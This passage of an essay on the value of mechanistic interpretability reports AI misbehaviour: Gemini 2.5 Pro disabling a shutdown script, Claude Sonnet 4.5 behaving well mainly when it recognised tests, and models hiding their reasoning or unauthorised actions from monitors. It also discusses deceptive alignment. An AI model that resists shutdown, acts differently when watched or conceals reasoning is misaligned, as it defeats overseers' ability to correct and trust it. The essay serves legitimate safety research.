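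Few papers report how long it took to explain a circuit. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, but they chose simple-looking circuits in models trained to have few connections. The IOI analysis needed separate experiments for each group of attention heads, and ARC's researchers could only partly explain a network with 16 neurons. With attribution graphs, most of the work is training the replacement model, which must be done before analyzing the first prompt.

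### What automation changes

Most search methods start from scratch for each behaviour. Khadka tried to avoid this by training a program to prune circuits by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). The program starts with the 3,000 edges that have the highest EAP-IG scores. At each step it removes one edge, a batch of edges, or all the edges leaving one component, and it can stop at any time. It gains reward for making the circuit smaller and loses reward if faithfulness falls too far.

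Khadka trained the program on twelve behaviours, then tested it on seven new ones. The table compares circuit size and forward-pass count for four of the ten behaviours in the final comparison. EAP-IG needs almost no further passes once it has scored the edges.

| Behaviour | ACDC edges | ACDC passes | EAP-IG edges | Program's edges | Program's passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 67 | 4,155 | 100 | 390 | 2,422 |
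| Completing a range of years | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 | 2,529 |
| IOI | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | Over 3,000 | 290 | 2,446 |

The program was faster than ACDC but left more edges for a person to explain. It improved on the scores it started from. Its circuits were at least as faithful as the same number of top-scoring edges on nine of the ten behaviours, and 30–50% of its edges were not among those top-scoring edges.

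Training the program took about 600,000 passes. On average, ACDC used about 8,300 passes per behaviour and the program about 2,500, so the program would have to analyse roughly 100 behaviours to save as many passes as its training used. This estimate assumes that the program's first attempts are good enough, but on at least four of the seven new behaviours their faithfulness was below 0.9. More training on the new behaviour helped, but took another 40,000 passes each time, more than ACDC uses for a whole search. Khadka claims no saving in total computation, and the program doesn't explain what the components do.

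Automating the explanation would save more staff time. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) lists successes in the field, including investigations systematic enough for AI agents to run. The neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues got from AI agents are a start, but describing neurons is only a small part of explaining a circuit. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as one of six main directions for the field and propose guardrails for it.

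Suppose agents cut the refund analysis from 15 days to three. It would then be worth doing with a chance of success as low as 7.5%, and the company could analyse every behaviour without screening them first. Each analysis would have an expected benefit of eight days, but 80% of them would now fail. If one failure in ten still produced a convincing wrong explanation that wasted 50 days, the expected loss would be four days per analysis. After subtracting the three days of work, the net gain would be only one day. If agents produced such explanations twice as often, each analysis would lose three days on average. Faster analysis therefore makes it more important to test explanations independently.

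Developers can also reduce the work a full analysis takes by changing the model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model further while removing edges, so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit. This circuit usually has fewer edges than a similarly accurate circuit from the original model. However, the explanation then describes the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

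### Do circuits help people change a model?

Finding circuits could be worth the effort if they helped developers compress, edit or steer a model better than simpler methods do. Seth and colleagues tested circuit scores in three kinds of intervention, mainly using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

The researchers first removed 30% of the model's components, ranking them by either a circuit score or a standard pruning measure. In the table, perplexity measures how badly the pruned model predicts ordinary text. The original model had a perplexity of 11.

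| Ranking method | Type | Share of original accuracy kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Standard | 102.7% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | Circuit | 98.6% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | Circuit | 92.7% | 56 |
| EAP | Circuit | 86.6% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | Circuit | 57.1% | 36 |
| Random | Control | 51.9% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | Circuit | 50.2% | 1,407 |
| Weight size | Standard | 50.1% | 3,335 |

The Taylor method uses gradients to estimate how much the model's loss would rise without a component, and it doesn't require a circuit. It kept the most accuracy on BoolQ. The best circuit method came close, but the worst did no better than removing components at random. The original accuracy was 75.5%, so keeping half of it means answering about 38% of yes-or-no questions correctly, which is worse than guessing.

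A developer couldn't have relied on faithfulness in the patching test to choose the best ranking method for pruning. Across ten methods, those with higher faithfulness tended to keep less accuracy after pruning (rank correlation −0.78), but the correlation changed sign on other tasks.

The second intervention was quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers less precisely. The researchers used circuit scores to decide which components to keep at full precision. This was not significantly worse than treating all components alike, but it wasn't shown to be better either. Faithfulness in the patching test didn't significantly predict how much accuracy the model kept, but faithfulness under zero ablation did (rank correlation 0.73), perhaps because deleting an activation is more like the damage from quantization than patching is.

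The researchers fine-tuned only the 30% of parameters that a circuit method ranked highest. Using IBCircuit's ranking gave an accuracy of 69.7%, compared with 66.7% for a random 30% and 67.7% for training the whole model. But across 16 combinations of ranking method and model, accuracy was 0.1 percentage points lower when parameters were chosen by circuit than when they were chosen at random. Updating only part of the model preserved its ability to predict ordinary text, but updating a random part worked about as well.

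These results suggest that a faithful circuit may not be useful, though most come from a single run. They are weaker evidence about full mechanistic analysis, because the interventions used only rankings of components, without explaining what the components do. CircuitKIT also includes tools for fact editing and steering, but these experiments don't test whether circuits improve either one.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Seth and colleagues found a circuit for refusing harmful requests. The circuit recovered 85% of the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests when they patched the rest of the model, but its output favoured complying with harmful requests when they set the rest to zero. A developer who relied only on the patching result to compress the model could remove the refusal behaviour they were trying to keep.

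### When the explanation adds something

Sometimes the explanation shows where to intervene. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions in a test by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), reported in *Circuits Updates*. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer.

The researchers traced the drop in accuracy to features that detect harm, which combine with a refusal feature to reduce the attention that certain heads give to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. This is good evidence for the explanation, and it gave the researchers a precise way to change the behaviour.

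The value of the circuit analysis still depends on how well a simpler method would have worked. One option is a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They can make one without finding a circuit, by comparing activations on prompts with and without the harmful statement. If steering restored accuracy just as well, the circuit analysis would have added an explanation but not a better intervention. Goel and colleagues present their results as preliminary.

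Knowing how a feature connects to the rest of the model may also save researchers from trying many features one by one to find those that steer the model's behaviour. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will do so. However, finding these connections requires only part of a circuit analysis.

A mechanistic explanation is most valuable when two possible causes produce the same behaviour in every available test but call for different decisions. In deceptive alignment, for example, a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal. Barez and colleagues argue that standard behavioural safety measures, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, are not robust to such failures. More tests of the same kind may not reveal that a model is only pretending to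 be safe.

This makes understanding such a model very valuable, but the analysis may still fail. Barez and colleagues say it's unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the serious failures that other methods miss. A developer may reasonably attempt an analysis that has a low chance of success because the decision matters so much. But finding no signs of deception is not strong evidence that the model is honest.

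An explanation can also lose its value when the model changes. *Circuit Condensation* cites earlier work in which fine-tuning preserved what a circuit did while changing the heads involved. A general explanation might still hold after such an update, but a monitor attached to particular heads might stop working. If developers update a model often, they may have to repeat part of the analysis each time.

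### Google DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

Research teams face a similar choice about their whole programme. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped pursuing a complete account of how neural networks work. The team now tries to solve specific problems that could contribute to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks.

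Google DeepMind asks researchers to start with a North Star, a goal that would bring them closer to safe AGI. They then choose a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is useful only if success on it would convince the researchers that they had made real progress. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. In another, researchers predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

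The team gives several reasons for the change. Recent models show behaviours that matter for safety, such as recognising when someone is testing them, so researchers no longer have to rely on artificial examples. Progress towards complete explanations has been disappointing, and existing methods struggle with large models, long written reasoning and tasks where a model acts on its own. Backup components make causal tests hard to interpret, and sparse autoencoders still leave large errors.

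The team's own work on sparse autoencoders also influenced the decision. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress mainly by the usual reconstruction and sparsity scores. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't tell how low the reconstruction error had to be before an autoencoder became useful.

The researchers learned more when they tested autoencoders on specific tasks. They had expected classifiers built from a few features to work better on unfamiliar data, but these mostly did not. They still found autoencoders useful for unexpected discoveries, but gave them a lower priority, and doubt they could have made that decision with any confidence without those tasks.

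The team now recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe or using a steering vector, and developing something more complicated only if these fail. It doesn't rule out exploration driven by curiosity, but advises limiting it, ideally to about two weeks. At the end, the researcher should look for a proxy task that can test whether the insight is real, and should usually move on if there isn't one to be found.

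### Steering a model that recognised its tests

In one of the team's main examples, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and at choosing the most ethical action when it recognised one, so the score no longer showed how it would behave outside tests.

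When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The most effective vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did no better. The experiment showed that the 0% score was misleading, even though the researchers didn't know in detail how the model recognised tests.

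The 8% figure is somewhat uncertain because steering can have side effects. If the vector also contained something related to misalignment, subtracting it might have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a central difficulty in this kind of research. A circuit could help if it separated the model's recognition of the test from its decision about how to behave. But the steering experiment was probably enough to answer the narrower question of whether Anthropic could trust its original score.

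Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the same case influenced his view of the field.

The team's own study of Gemini 2.5 Pro needed even less analysis. The researchers asked the model to solve a series of maths problems and told it it would be shut down after requesting a certain task. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. When the researchers said clearly that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

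The researchers wanted to know whether Gemini's behaviour had a harmless cause. Changing the prompt gave them a quick causal test, so they stopped without looking for a circuit, which might have explained how Gemini weighed the two instructions.

### What proxy tasks can miss

Success on a proxy task can stop indicating progress toward the real goal. Google DeepMind acknowledges this with the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people without writing down its intention. The team's answer is to keep checking for ways a method could succeed at the task but fail at the goal, test methods on different data, and replace the task if necessary.

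That answer is only as good as the researchers' ability to notice the difference. The goal usually concerns future models, which nobody can test yet, so a method might fail for the first time on the models that matter most. Abandoning proxy tasks wouldn't help, because a complete explanation of today's models might not apply to future ones either. But the risk is a reason to use several different tasks and to be wary of success on just one.

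Other researchers object that the most important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that their uses are hard to predict. Newton could not have foreseen everything people would later do with mechanics when he chose to study it. A strict time limit might end the most valuable projects before they produced measurable results.

The Google DeepMind team concedes that this may be true, and its members disagree about how much of this work to do. They want some researchers to continue basic science, but think the field already has too much of it because many researchers find it appealing. They also say that long-term progress usually comes in smaller steps, which researchers can test along the way. At the two-week limit, a researcher deliberately decides whether to continue, and can do so if they have promising ideas.

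This reply depends on the current balance of the field, which the team admits is hard to judge. The decision rule doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody knows how likely an unforeseen discovery is. In the refund example, a foreseeable benefit made a correct explanation worth 40 days. A 1% chance of a discovery that saved 5,000 days would add another 50, more than doubling the value, but the chance could just as easily be 0.01%, and people could make a similar claim for almost any project. Unpredictable benefits are a good reason to fund some open-ended research, but they don't help much in choosing which circuit to analyse next.

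### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed for a complete account of how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now focuses more on research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at different levels of abstraction, instead of always starting with small components and their connections.

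One reason to do a full mechanistic analysis is that Anthropic needs interpretability for its current safety work. The company wants to understand why models misbehave, catch misbehaviour during training and use, and predict how training will affect future models.

Another reason is that a simpler method, reading a model's written reasoning, may be becoming less effective. It works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, methods that inspect a model's activations will become more valuable, including those that don't require finding a circuit.

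AI systems have also caused real incidents. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on people and systems, and models' attempts to conceal actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators need to know what influenced the model's decisions and explain this clearly to the public. The answer could affect how a developer retrains the model or whether to restrict its use, so these cases can justify much more work than a harmless grammatical error does.

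The team still needs causal explanations under its new priorities, but it looks for different ones. According to Lindsey, investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Researchers may be able to establish this for a single incident without finding a complete circuit for the behaviour.
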